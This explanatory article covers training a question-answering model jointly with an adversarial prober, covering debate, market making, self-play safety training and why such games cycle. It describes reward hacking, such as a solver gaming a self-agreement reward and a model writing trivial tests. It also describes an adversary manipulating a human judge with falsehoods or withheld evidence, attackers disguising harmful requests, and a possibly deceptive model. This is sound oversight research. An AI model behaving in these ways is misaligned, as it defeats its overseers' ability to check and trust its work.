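# Training a question-answering model jointly with an adversary that generates its test questions: how to keep the process stable

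## What is trained together and why the target moves

Adversarial joint training improves one model by training a second to find its mistakes. The first model, the answerer, answers questions and is usually the one its developers intend to use. The second, the prober, produces probes, which are the questions, arguments or criticisms most likely to expose a wrong answer. A judge, which may be a person, another model or a program that checks answers, decides how well each model did. Both models keep learning throughout. Some papers call the answerer the defender, solver, generator or estimator, and the prober the attacker, proposer, critic or adversary.

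The idea of training a solver against tests that adapt to it is older than language models. In 1990 the computer scientist Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. He evolved the test lists alongside the networks instead of choosing them at random, and gave lists higher scores when the networks failed to sort them. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) reports that this improved his results significantly and drew wide interest. It also reports that other researchers later found that paired populations could cycle, progress in unwanted directions or stop progressing.

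In AI safety, the method addresses the worry that a model's answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person checking it to notice. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models to point out such flaws to a human judge.

### Policies, rewards and games

A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called its parameters. With the parameters fixed, the model is a policy, which means it gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it does more of whatever earned the reward. Reinforcement learning is this loop of acting,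 receiving a reward and adjusting the policy.

For a language model, the action is a whole reply. The adjustment is a gradient step, a small change to all the parameters in the direction that should raise the expected reward fastest. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that the developers save during training.

The reward is usually only a stand-in for what the developers want, so many of them charge the policy for drifting away from a reference model, typically the checkpoint from which training began. This charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Training then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

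expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task. Some recent training runs omit the penalty.

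When two policies train together, each one's reward depends on what the other does, so the terms of game theory apply. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Why train the prober at all

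Models memorize fixed lists of hard questions, although such a list would be much simpler to use than an adversary. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks screened by expert engineers, was a standard measure of coding ability for a year and a half. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which every leading model tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, the original human-written fix or details of the task text word for word. Exam questions in prose have the same weakness. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded versions of 100 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects. When the new wording referred to its subject only indirectly, the models' accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics.

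Writing new questions by hand does not keep up either. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a harder replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from solving 23.3% of the benchmark's public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken, for instance because hidden tests checked for things the instructions never mentioned. Questions that are both hard and fair are evidently scarce, even when teams of engineers check them.

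Some evidence for continuing to train the prober, rather than training it once and freezing it, comes from Core War, a programming game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs that each beat one fixed opponent. Together, these programs defeated or matched 283 of 294 human designs, but any single one defeated only about 28%, because each had specialised in its training opponent. Evolving each new program against all its predecessors instead made the programs steadily more general. Core War is very different from question answering, and evolution is not gradient learning, so this evidence is not conclusive.

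### Four arrangements

The oversight schemes and experiments that use such a pair differ in what the prober produces and in who judges it.

In Evan Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making*, the answerer predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The prober then writes something intended to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that prediction, and the answerer revises its prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The developers deploy the answerer and discard the prober.

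In the original debate proposal, two models argue before a human, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version in which one model solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. A weaker model, whose parameters stay fixed, votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes go to the solver, it earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

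*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a defender with an attacker. The attacker receives a harmful or innocent request and rewrites it in disguised form. It is rewarded if the defender produces something harmful or refuses an innocent request. Without the innocent requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

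A solver can be trained against a question-writer. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the question-writer produces a short computer program and an input for it. A computer runs the program and records the output, and a gate decides whether the task enters the training data. The solver then predicts the output. In the version where the solver's answers are checked against the recorded output, the question-writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate, the share of its attempts that are correct. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces this arrangement to two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, that start from a base model and use no human-written tasks.

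The "two models" are often a single network used in two roles, as in the experiments of Kenton, Liu, Pu and their colleagues, where the network gets different instructions for each role.

### Three rounds of a small game

In an invented example, an answerer gets three kinds of question: successive percentages (such as the final price after a 20% rise and then a 20% fall), dates that cross a leap day, and counting the letters in a word. The prober gets a reward of 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, and the answerer gets the reverse. The two take turns learning here so that the arithmetic is easy to follow, although in most real runs both learn at once.

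At the start, the answerer gets 60% of the percentage questions wrong, 30% of the date questions and 10% of the letter-counting questions. A prober that writes all three kinds equally often gets an average reward of 0.33. In round one, the prober learns to write only percentage questions, and its average reward rises to 0.60.

In round two, the answerer trains only on successive percentages and learns to get just 5% of these questions wrong. The prober's reward drops from 0.60 to 0.05, even though its parameters have not changed. It would now get a higher reward by writing questions at random than by using the skill it learned in round one.

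In round three the prober switches to leap-day questions, which earn it a reward of 0.30. The answerer trains on these and learns them too. Its training no longer includes percentage questions, and its error on them gradually rises back to 40%.

| Answerer's error rate | Percentages | Leap days | Letter counts | Prober's best choice next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 10% | Percentages |
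| After round two | 5% | 30% | 10% | Leap days |
| After round three | 40% | 5% | 10% | Percentages |

The reason is visible in the formulas. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the shares of the three kinds among the probes, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the answerer's error rates on them. Then

prober's expected reward = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃

answerer's expected reward = p₁(1 − e₁) + p₂(1 − e₂) + p₃(1 − e₃)

The two always add up to 1. The prober controls only the shares, and the answerer controls only the error rates. The error rates determine how much the prober gains from asking about each subject, and the shares determine how much each subject counts towards the answerer's result, so whenever one model learns, the other's target changes.

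In Lambert's thermostat example, the room follows the same physics throughout training, so a higher reward means a better thermostat. In the small game, by contrast, the prober's reward falls from 0.60 in round one to 0.05 in round two even though its skill hasn't changed. A reward curve alone therefore can't show whether a side is getting worse or its opponent is getting better.

Researchers describe this sequence in real designs. Liu and colleagues rely on the defender fixing a weakness after a successful attack, which changes which attacks are rewarded. Hubinger treats the same sequence as a reason to keep only the predictor. Because the predictor keeps updating its estimate to account for the prober's arguments, the prober has what *AI safety via market making* calls a "highly unstable objective" and is unlikely to be of much use afterwards.

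### What "stable" can mean

People who call a joint training run stable may mean any of three things. The parameters may have settled, so that successive checkpoints are nearly identical. The answerer's worst-case performance, its score on the kind of probe it handles worst, may have stopped falling. Or the probes may still be revealing mistakes, so that there is still something to learn. A run can be stable in one of these senses without being stable in the others.

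Pu and colleagues produced a solver whose parameters settled but whose answers were almost all wrong. In some of their runs, the solver's reward did not depend on the true output. The solver answered each question sixteen times, and the reward for each answer was the share of the sixteen that agreed with it. With the gate switched off, the solver drifted towards giving the same answer every time. Once all sixteen agree, the reward is at its maximum whether or not the answer is right, so the gradient vanishes and the solver's parameters stop changing. In the run where the question-writer had no access to the truth either, accuracy fell from about 14% before training to 0.7%. No probe could reveal the errors, because the reward did not measure correctness.

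Worst-case performance can stay high while the other two fail. Suppose the answerer in the small game masters all three kinds of question. The prober is then rewarded only when the judge marks a right answer wrong, and these errors change the prober's parameters in no consistent direction. The prober never settles and its probes reveal nothing, even though the answerer does well on every kind of question.

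The three rounds above show the remaining case. The prober found real mistakes every time it moved, but neither side settled. The answerer's worst error rate fell from 60% to 30%, then rose again to 40%. In evolutionary computing, the long-run version of this is called a "mediocre stable state". *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes it as a cycle in which the populations repeatedly adopt the same limited set of solutions, giving an impression of competition without improving.

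Anyone who plans to deploy the answerer cares most about its worst case, which is also the hardest of the three to observe. Kenton and colleagues point out that on tasks without an answer key, developers cannot measure accuracy to pick the best checkpoint, so they must rely on training to reach a good policy and stay there. They used mathematics problems with known answers to see what can go wrong. When they trained a solver against the judge without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

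Liu and colleagues prove that if their attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe according to the reward model that acts as judge. The proof assumes that a plain refusal counts as safe. It doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium, and the guarantee is only as good as the judge. The solver that agreed with itself sixteen times out of sixteen was also playing a best response, but to a reward that had nothing to do with truth. Irving and colleagues recognized in 2018 that training might not reach the equilibrium. They hoped that honest argument would be the equilibrium of debate, but warned that unstable training might produce models that learn honesty, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest opponent.

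That sequence is an example of cycling, in which the players keep changing strategy and return to earlier ones without lasting progress. In mode collapse, the prober produces only a few kinds of probe, even if instructed to vary them. For example, the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender ended up writing mostly about disinformation and social media campaigns. In disengagement, the probes become so hard or so easy that every answer gets the same score and neither side learns.

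## Choosing what the answerer and the prober are rewarded for

In the small game about percentages and leap days, every gain for the prober was a loss for the answerer. Developers can also give the two models goals that differ without being opposites. Evan Hubinger's 2020 market-making proposal does this, and the comments under it discuss in detail what might go wrong.

### The loop and its two losses

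In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger calls the answerer M and the prober Adv. For a yes-or-no question, training runs like this:

1. M reads the question and gives a probability, p₀, that a human will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. Adv, which can query M freely, writes a string of text meant to move that forecast as far as possible.
3. M reads the question again with the string attached and makes a new forecast, p₁.
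4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast stops moving or the rounds run out.
5. The human reads everything Adv wrote and gives a final probability, p*, that the answer is yes.
6. Both models receive a loss for each round and adjust their parameters.

After training, M answers new questions alone.

A loss is a reward with its sign reversed, so training makes it as small as possible. In round t, M's loss is

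−p* log(pₜ) − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

The first term penalizes M for giving "yes" a low probability, and its weight grows as the human leans more towards yes. The second term does the same for "no". The sum is smallest when pₜ equals p*. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, which *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) describes as strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the probabilities it believes. M's target in every round is the human's final opinion, so a good M predicts that opinion rather than what the latest string would make the human think temporarily.

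Adv's loss is

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

which is minus the distance the forecast moved, in either direction. The last round has no later forecast, so the developers can use p* in its place or run M once more.

The same scheme works for questions with open answers. M gives a probability to every reply the human might write, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the human's actual reply. Adv's loss becomes −KL(M's next forecast, M's current forecast), using the same divergence as the KL penalty.

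### Three rounds with numbers

This example uses invented probabilities for the question "Does a price that rises 20% and then falls 20% end up below where it started?" The human's final probability is p* = 0.95, which we also use as the missing forecast after round three.

| Round | M's forecast | Adv's string | Next forecast | M's loss | Adv's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | "100 rises to 120. A fifth of 120 is 24, which leaves 96." | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.45 |
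| 2 | 0.85 | "This happens at any price, because the fall applies to the larger amount." | 0.95 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | "Equal percentages cancel out." | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |

M's loss cannot fall below 0.20 here (with natural logarithms) because the human never becomes certain. If M had forecast 0.95 at the start, its loss would have been 0.20 in all three rounds, and Adv would have received no reward for any of its strings. Training pushes M towards that forecast, which makes Adv's objective unstable, because the string that brought Adv a reward of 0.45 in this run will bring none once M has learned from it.

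### Why a settled forecast should mean something

Hubinger got the idea from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay one dollar if some event happens. A price of 40 cents then corresponds to a probability of 0.40. Suppose a trader with a budget B can also change the event's probability, from p to q. The trader can spend the budget on "yes" shares at p each or on "no" shares at 1 − p each, so the best expected payout is

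B × max(q/p, (1 − q)/(1 − p))

At a price of 0.40, a trader who bets 100 dollars on the event and then raises its probability to 0.85 has an expected payout of 212.50 dollars. Betting 100 dollars against the event and lowering its probability to 0.15 gives an expected payout of about 141.67 dollars. In each direction, the payout grows with the distance between the resulting probability q and the price p. If the price holds steady while such traders are looking for profitable actions, it is presumably already close to what the probability would be after all the worthwhile actions.

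Now let the event be "the human answers yes" and let the actions be arguments. M is the market maker, which sets the price, and Adv is the trader. A forecast that Adv cannot move should predict what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument, including those nobody has written down.

However, "every argument" can only mean every argument that Adv can find. Adv also tries one string at a time, so it may miss two points that persuade only together and do not fit into one string. Hubinger claims only that no single further argument would move the forecast much.

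### Why each model should look only one step ahead

The proposal needs both models to be myopic, which means that each tries to reduce its loss in the current round and ignores later rounds. In round one of the example, a myopic Adv chooses the worked figures because they move the forecast by 0.45. The false claim that equal percentages cancel might move it by only 0.25, from 0.40 to 0.15. An Adv that maximized its total reward over the whole run would start with the false claim. If M has not yet learned to expect the correction, the forecast then goes from 0.40 to 0.15, 0.85 and 0.95, and Adv's total reward is 1.05 instead of 0.55. With the KL version of the loss, the total is 1.41 instead of 0.48.

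Hubinger worries that an Adv optimizing for long-term reward would release its information slowly, in tiny pieces. Katja Grace had earlier suggested getting the truth out of a liar by paying whenever the liar's information changes your mind, and Paul Christiano concluded that the scheme fails for this reason. Adv's loss limits the problem somewhat, because pieces that all push the same way earn nothing extra. The steps from 0.40 to 0.95 add up to 0.55 however small they are. (Under the KL version, they earn less than one large jump.) Slow release earns more when the pieces push in opposite directions, and real evidence is often mixed.

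Economists have found a similar divide between impatient and patient traders. According to *Designing Informative Securities* (2012), traders who care only about the current round report their true beliefs each time under a strictly proper scoring rule. With patient traders, equilibria are hard to compute, and the paper left open whether they always exist. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) adds that traders have a reason to bluff or hold back when pieces of information are worth more in combination, and to trade early when the pieces overlap. These results apply better to M than to Adv, because a market trader who moves the price away from the truth loses money, while Adv earns the same for a move in either direction.

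To enforce myopia, Hubinger would add a term to each model's loss that increases with the estimated probability that the model is planning beyond the current step. The human makes this estimate with M's help. Debate needs a weaker kind of myopia, in which a debater may plan within one debate but not across debates. Hubinger expects the stricter kind to be easier to check, because the overseer only has to detect whether there is any multi-step planning, not how far ahead it reaches. He also warns that a predictor is not automatically myopic, because its forecast can influence the opinion it is forecasting, so it might learn to make its predictions come true.

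Language-model experiments offer some support for training one step at a time. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforced the earlier choice of tests, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that gave bad code a high measured reward. When each step learned only from its own reward, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on held-out tests.

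Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the incentive for multi-step schemes, but it does not guarantee that the model has none. It also does not prevent undesired behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as Adv moving the forecast with one well-made falsehood. They also found that the schemes returned when each step was rewarded by having a frozen copy of the model continue from it and scoring the outcome, because the model learned to coordinate with the copy. Adv's reward likewise depends on how another model reacts to its text, so myopia probably will not stop Adv from exploiting M's quirks.

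Designing a training algorithm to optimize only the present reward does not guarantee that the agent will ignore future rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test in which an agent gets the most immediate reward by defecting against its future self, and the most reward over time by cooperating with it. A myopic agent, which considers only the present reward, should always defect, but some algorithms designed to be myopic learned to cooperate. The paper calls myopia "non-trivial to implement".

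### Objections to market making

A forecast can also stop changing for bad reasons. One commenter imagined a first string that changes the human's mind and persuades them not to read anything further, so no later argument can change the forecast. The commenter noted that debate has the same weakness.

Hubinger also worries about less extreme cases, where some false arguments may persuade people more than any true one, even after they have heard all the counterarguments. He thinks market making probably does better than debate here because it isn't limited to two sides, though he doesn't hold this view strongly. His main remedy is cross-examination. Each string comes with a copy of the Adv that wrote it, and the next Adv can question that copy or inspect its workings. If the next Adv exposes a lie, the forecast swings back and that Adv gets a large reward. M should eventually learn that lies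 get exposed, and then a lie no longer moves its forecast. This works only for lies that Adv can expose and the human can recognize once exposed.

Another commenter asked about questions that take far longer to settle than anything in training, such as asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict the human's opinion at that point, which may be close to arbitrary on a hard question. Hubinger had meant training to continue until the forecast converged. He said he could not tell how M would extrapolate to harder questions, and he guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model.

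Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, argued that debate can settle harder questions than market making with the same amount of reading. Suppose a judge wants the sum of 1,024 numbers but can only add two at a time. In a debate, one side states the total and the totals of the two halves. The other side picks the half it disputes, and they keep halving until, after about ten steps, they reach a claim the judge can check. A market-making judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so Adv has to show all 1,023 additions. In complexity terms, Shah placed market making in NP, the class of problems whose solutions have short, checkable proofs. He placed debate in PSPACE, which contains NP and allows very long computations that need little memory.

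Hubinger's answer was to let Adv quote M's own forecasts as evidence. The judge accepts only two arguments: that the sum of a single number is that number, and that the sum of a list equals M's forecast for its first half plus M's forecast for its second half. If M gets the sum of a one-number list wrong, Adv can correct it and earn a reward, so a fully trained M gets these lists right. If M is right about all shorter lists, Adv can use those forecasts to expose any mistake about a list one number longer, so M must get that right too. So by this argument, M gives the correct sum at once. Hubinger's follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, places market making in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, and plain debate in PSPACE, assuming in both cases that the models play optimally.

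Shah replied that this requires the human to trust forecasts they cannot check while M is still learning and some of its forecasts are worthless. Arithmetic also has an obvious order from small cases to large ones, which most questions lack. Without that order, arguments can be circular. For example, M's wrong answer to 2 + 5 can support its wrong answer to 8 − 5, and vice versa. I find this reply hard to rebut because the proof describes M after successful training, and whether training will succeed is still an open question.

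Shah also doubted that the game between the two models has a stable equilibrium. In his example, someone flips many coins and the human must estimate how many came up heads. The human can look only at coins that Adv reveals and counts each hidden coin as half a head, so each revealed coin shifts the estimate by half a head. If M gives the true count from the start and never changes it, Adv gets no reward. But if Adv reveals a random coin in some rounds and nothing in others, M can't know which coins the human will see, so its forecast keeps changing and Adv keeps getting rewarded.

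Hubinger answered that an Adv that withholds evidence to keep M uncertain is not myopic in his sense, because it chooses its behaviour for the effect on M's training, whereas a myopic Adv treats M as given. He agreed that a myopic training algorithm avoids rewarding non-myopic behaviour but does not rule it out. Shah still expected the coin example not to converge on the truth, even with unlimited data.

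### What researchers have run

Holmes built a toy version for a 2024 course and showed in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* that openly available language models can play both roles. The toy version did not include the reinforcement learning steps.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger version, also without training. They prompted the same model to play both market maker and trader, and used no human judge. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the trader wrote one sentence to shift the probability. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. They compared the accuracy of the first and final judgments on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

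Models from the Qwen3 family gained most, improving by an average of 6% to 10% on each set. The GPT and Llama families gained less and did slightly worse on the justice set. Two open-weight GPT models got worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate showed larger relative gains in some configurations.

These results are little help in judging the proposal's riskier parts. A model that answers again may improve simply because it has had a second try, and comparing its new answer with its first cannot separate this effect from that of the trader's arguments. The stopping rule is loose, because forecasts of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 would count as settled while still climbing. The trader was also instructed not to make up information, whereas Hubinger's Adv learns to use whatever moves the forecast. The experiment did not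 update any parameters, so it could not show whether the pair would be stable in training.

### Opposed rewards and rewards that differ

Debate is a zero-sum game. Kenton and colleagues' split of 0.75 and 0.25 between solver and critic works the same way, since the rewards always add up to 1 and any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Shah pointed out that market making is not a game in the usual sense, because Adv's strings change the situation Adv faces next and its training deliberately ignores this.

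Any game with finitely many strategies has a Nash equilibrium if the players may choose among them at random, whether or not their rewards are opposed. If the prober's reward is exactly minus the answerer's, the equilibrium also guarantees the answerer a minimum reward, because a prober that cannot gain by switching strategy cannot hurt the answerer by switching either. This minimum holds against every possible prober and is the same at every equilibrium.

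The safety proof by Liu and colleagues uses this fact. Their defender can always refuse, and in the proof a refusal earns exactly zero. If some prompt drew a reply with a negative expected reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt and the defender would do better by refusing it, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium.

With rewards that differ, the floor can disappear. Suppose an answerer has time to study only one of two subjects before the prober asks its question. Its error rates are:

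| | Prober asks about percentages | Prober asks about leap days |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer studied percentages | 5% | 50% |
| Answerer studied leap days | 50% | 5% |

If the prober is rewarded when the answerer is wrong, the answerer does best by tossing a coin to choose between studying percentages and leap days. Its expected error is then 27.5% whichever subject the prober asks about. Developers who want to discourage impossible questions might instead reward the prober when the answerer is right. One equilibrium is then for the answerer to study percentages and the prober to ask about them, and another is for both to choose leap days. In either case, the measured error is only 5%, and neither model gains by switching alone. Because the prober never asks about the other subject, the measured error doesn't show that the answerer still gets half of those questions wrong.

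A stricter kind of equilibrium can restore the guarantee. *MAGIC* (2026) gives its attacker and defender separate rewards and has the defender reply after seeing the attacker's prompt. It aims for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's reply must be the best available for every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, so the defender is safe whatever the prompt. Training doesn't cover every prompt, because the defender practises only on those the attacker writes. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) proves that its own pair of differing objectives has exactly one equilibrium, but the proof assumes that the probability of each reply can be adjusted separately, whereas in a neural network these probabilities all depend on the same parameters.

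A prober rewarded only for wrong answers earns as much from an unanswerable question as from one that exposes a real mistake, which is a good reason not to make its reward the exact opposite of the answerer's. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) analyses the downside of a limited departure from exact opposition. Its attacker's reward is U + C and its defender's is −U + C, where U is the opposed part and C is a shared term. C helps distinguish a successful defence from a case in which the attacker never posed a real threat, since U alone can confuse the two.

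Suppose that neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, and that C never varies by more than Δ. When the attacker switches,

change in U = change in the attacker's reward − change in C ≤ ε + Δ

The same holds for the defender, so the pair is also within ε + Δ of an equilibrium of the zero-sum game. If the shared term varies by at most 0.1 and the players are exactly at equilibrium, no other attacker could lower the defender's zero-sum reward by more than 0.1. A prober that is rewarded most when the answerer is right about half the time makes the game much further from zero-sum, so the bound may be too loose to be useful. The result also applies only to players already at or near an equilibrium, and *Reflections and Fragments* does not claim that training will bring them there.

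## Why the two can circle without settling

The worst-case guarantees for zero-sum games hold only at an equilibrium, and the most obvious way of training two learners fails to reach one even in very simple games.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Suppose an answerer studies percentages, leap days and letter counts in turn and gradually forgets each one, so that it gets 10% of questions wrong on the subject it studied most recently, 50% on the one before that, and 90% on the one it studied longest ago.

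| Answerer last studied | Error on percentages | Error on leap days | Error on letter counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Leap days | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Letter counts | 90% | 50% | 10% |

This is rock-paper-scissors with 50% as the draw. Each row beats one kind of probe, loses to another and ties with the third.

If the answerer has to commit to one row and the prober knows which, the prober can push the error rate to 90%. If the prober has to commit to one column, the answerer can hold the error rate to 10%. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that this advantage of moving second disappears once both players may choose at random. Let V(p, q) be the expected error rate when the prober picks columns with probabilities p and the answerer picks rows with probabilities q. Then

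min over q of [max over p of V(p, q)] = max over p of [min over q of V(p, q)]

On the left side, the answerer reveals its probabilities first, and on the right side, the prober does. Both sides equal 50% in this game, and each player guarantees that value by choosing each of its three options a third of the time.

The duality gap measures how far a pair is from equilibrium:

gap = (highest error any prober could cause against q) − (lowest error any answerer could achieve against p)

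The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. When each player in the table sticks to one option, it is 90 − 10 = 80 points.

The theorem gives no method for finding the right probabilities. It also applies only when the list of options is finite, because some games with infinitely many options have no value on which the two sides agree. A single checkpoint of this answerer is always one row, so it cannot be the equilibrium, which here is a random mixture of rows.

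When the two players respond to each other, as in the earlier three-round game, the prober asks about leap days, then letter counts, then percentages, then leap days again, always returning to the subject the answerer has forgotten. Every round exposes many mistakes and training corrects them, but the answerer's worst error rate stays at 90%.

### Gradient steps in the game xy

Real training moves in small gradient steps instead of switching abruptly. The simplest game for testing whether small steps prevent the circling has one number for each player. The first player chooses x to lower f(x, y) = xy, and the second chooses y to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0.

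The earlier example has this form. The answerer has time to study only one of two subjects, and its error rate is 5% on that subject and 50% on the other. Let x be the probability that it studies leap days, minus one half, and let y be the probability that the prober asks about percentages, minus one half. The expected error is then 0.275 + 0.9xy.

Gradient descent-ascent has both players take gradient steps on the same objective, one downhill and the other uphill. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so with steps of size η taken at the same moment,

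new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel:

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01. From (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). It circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and its distance from equilibrium grows to about 1.65 times the starting distance after 100 steps and about 145 times after 1,000.

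The gradient always points at right angles to the line to the equilibrium, so each straight step lands slightly outside the circle. Smaller steps slow this outward drift but don't reverse it. In the version with probabilities, x and y must stay between −1/2 and 1/2, so the spiral reaches those limits and the players end up switching between nearly pure strategies, much as they did in the table.

Developers can instead let the players take turns, with y responding to the new x. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then never changes. With η = 0.1, a pair that starts at distance 1 stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 forever. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves the general version for games of this type: if the steps are small enough, the strategies neither run away nor approach the equilibrium. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence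 of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), most practitioners already take turns when they train generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair an image generator with a discriminator that tries to tell its images from real ones. Taking turns stops the blow-up but not the circling. (Developers can also let one side learn much faster than the other.)

### Looking ahead before moving

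The extragradient method does make the pair converge. Each player takes a trial step, both compute gradients at the trial point, and then both go back and take the real step using those gradients:

trial x = x − ηy, trial y = y + ηx

new x = x − η(trial y), new y = y + η(trial x)

From (1, 0) the trial point is (1, 0.1). The real step goes to (0.99, 0.1), which is closer to the equilibrium than the starting point is. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) show in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 for η = 0.1. The distance falls to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps and to 0.007 after 1,000. The method works because each player's update uses the opponent's trial position instead of its current one.

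The drawback is that every update needs two gradients. For a pair of language models, that means generating and judging two batches of probes and answers, which is often the most compute-intensive part of training.

Optimistic updates avoid most of this cost by guessing the next gradient from the last two. Each player steps along

2 × (current gradient) − (previous gradient)

which assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. In the game xy with η = 0.1, the squared distance eventually shrinks by a factor of about 0.99 per step, nearly the same as for extragradient. Gidel and colleagues derived a closely related method, which they call extrapolation from the past.

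### The average can converge when the latest checkpoint does not

*Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines last-iterate convergence as the most recent strategies approaching a Nash equilibrium. Many older guarantees cover only the average of all strategies so far. When the players of xy take turns, their positions never get close to zero, but the average of those positions does, and its distance from zero after t steps is proportional to 1/(ηt). When they move simultaneously, even the average diverges.

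Suppose the developers of the forgetful answerer save three checkpoints, one for each row of the table, and pick one at random for every question. Users then see a 50% error rate on every subject, which is the best guarantee possible in this game. If the developers deploy only the last checkpoint, users see a 90% error rate on one subject, because that checkpoint is no stronger than the earlier ones even though the average has converged.

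Averaging the parameters of the three checkpoints is not a safe substitute, because a neural network's parameters determine its reply probabilities in a complicated way, and a network with averaged parameters may behave unlike any of the originals. In xy, averaging the parameters does average the strategies, because the parameters are the strategies. The developers could also serve several checkpoints, choosing among them at random, at extra cost. DeepMind (2019) similarly tested an early version of AlphaStar, its system for the video game StarCraft II, by having professional players face agents drawn from an equilibrium mixture over many trained agents. The final version used one network for each of the game's three playable races.

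### Penalties that hold the players near a reference

Whether regularisation, such as the KL penalty, stops the circling depends on how it enters the learning rule. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied players who respond to their accumulated past rewards, with a regulariser that smooths the choice. In zero-sum games, almost every such pair returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whatever regulariser each player uses. The accumulated rewards can keep growing, while the regulariser's weight stays fixed.

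A penalty inside the objective works differently, because it applies with full force at every step. Add one to each side of xy:

f(x, y) = xy + (τ/2)x² − (τ/2)y²

Ordinary simultaneous steps now multiply the squared distance by (1 − ητ)² + η². When η and τ are both 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, the same as for extragradient without a penalty. With η still at 0.1, the pair spirals outward again if τ falls below about 0.05.

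The penalty also moves the point where the players settle, unless the reference is the equilibrium, as it is here. If the reference were at distance 1 from the equilibrium, the pair with τ = 0.1 would settle about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. A stronger penalty makes the players settle faster but less accurately, so developers may want to weaken it over time or move the reference as training proceeds.

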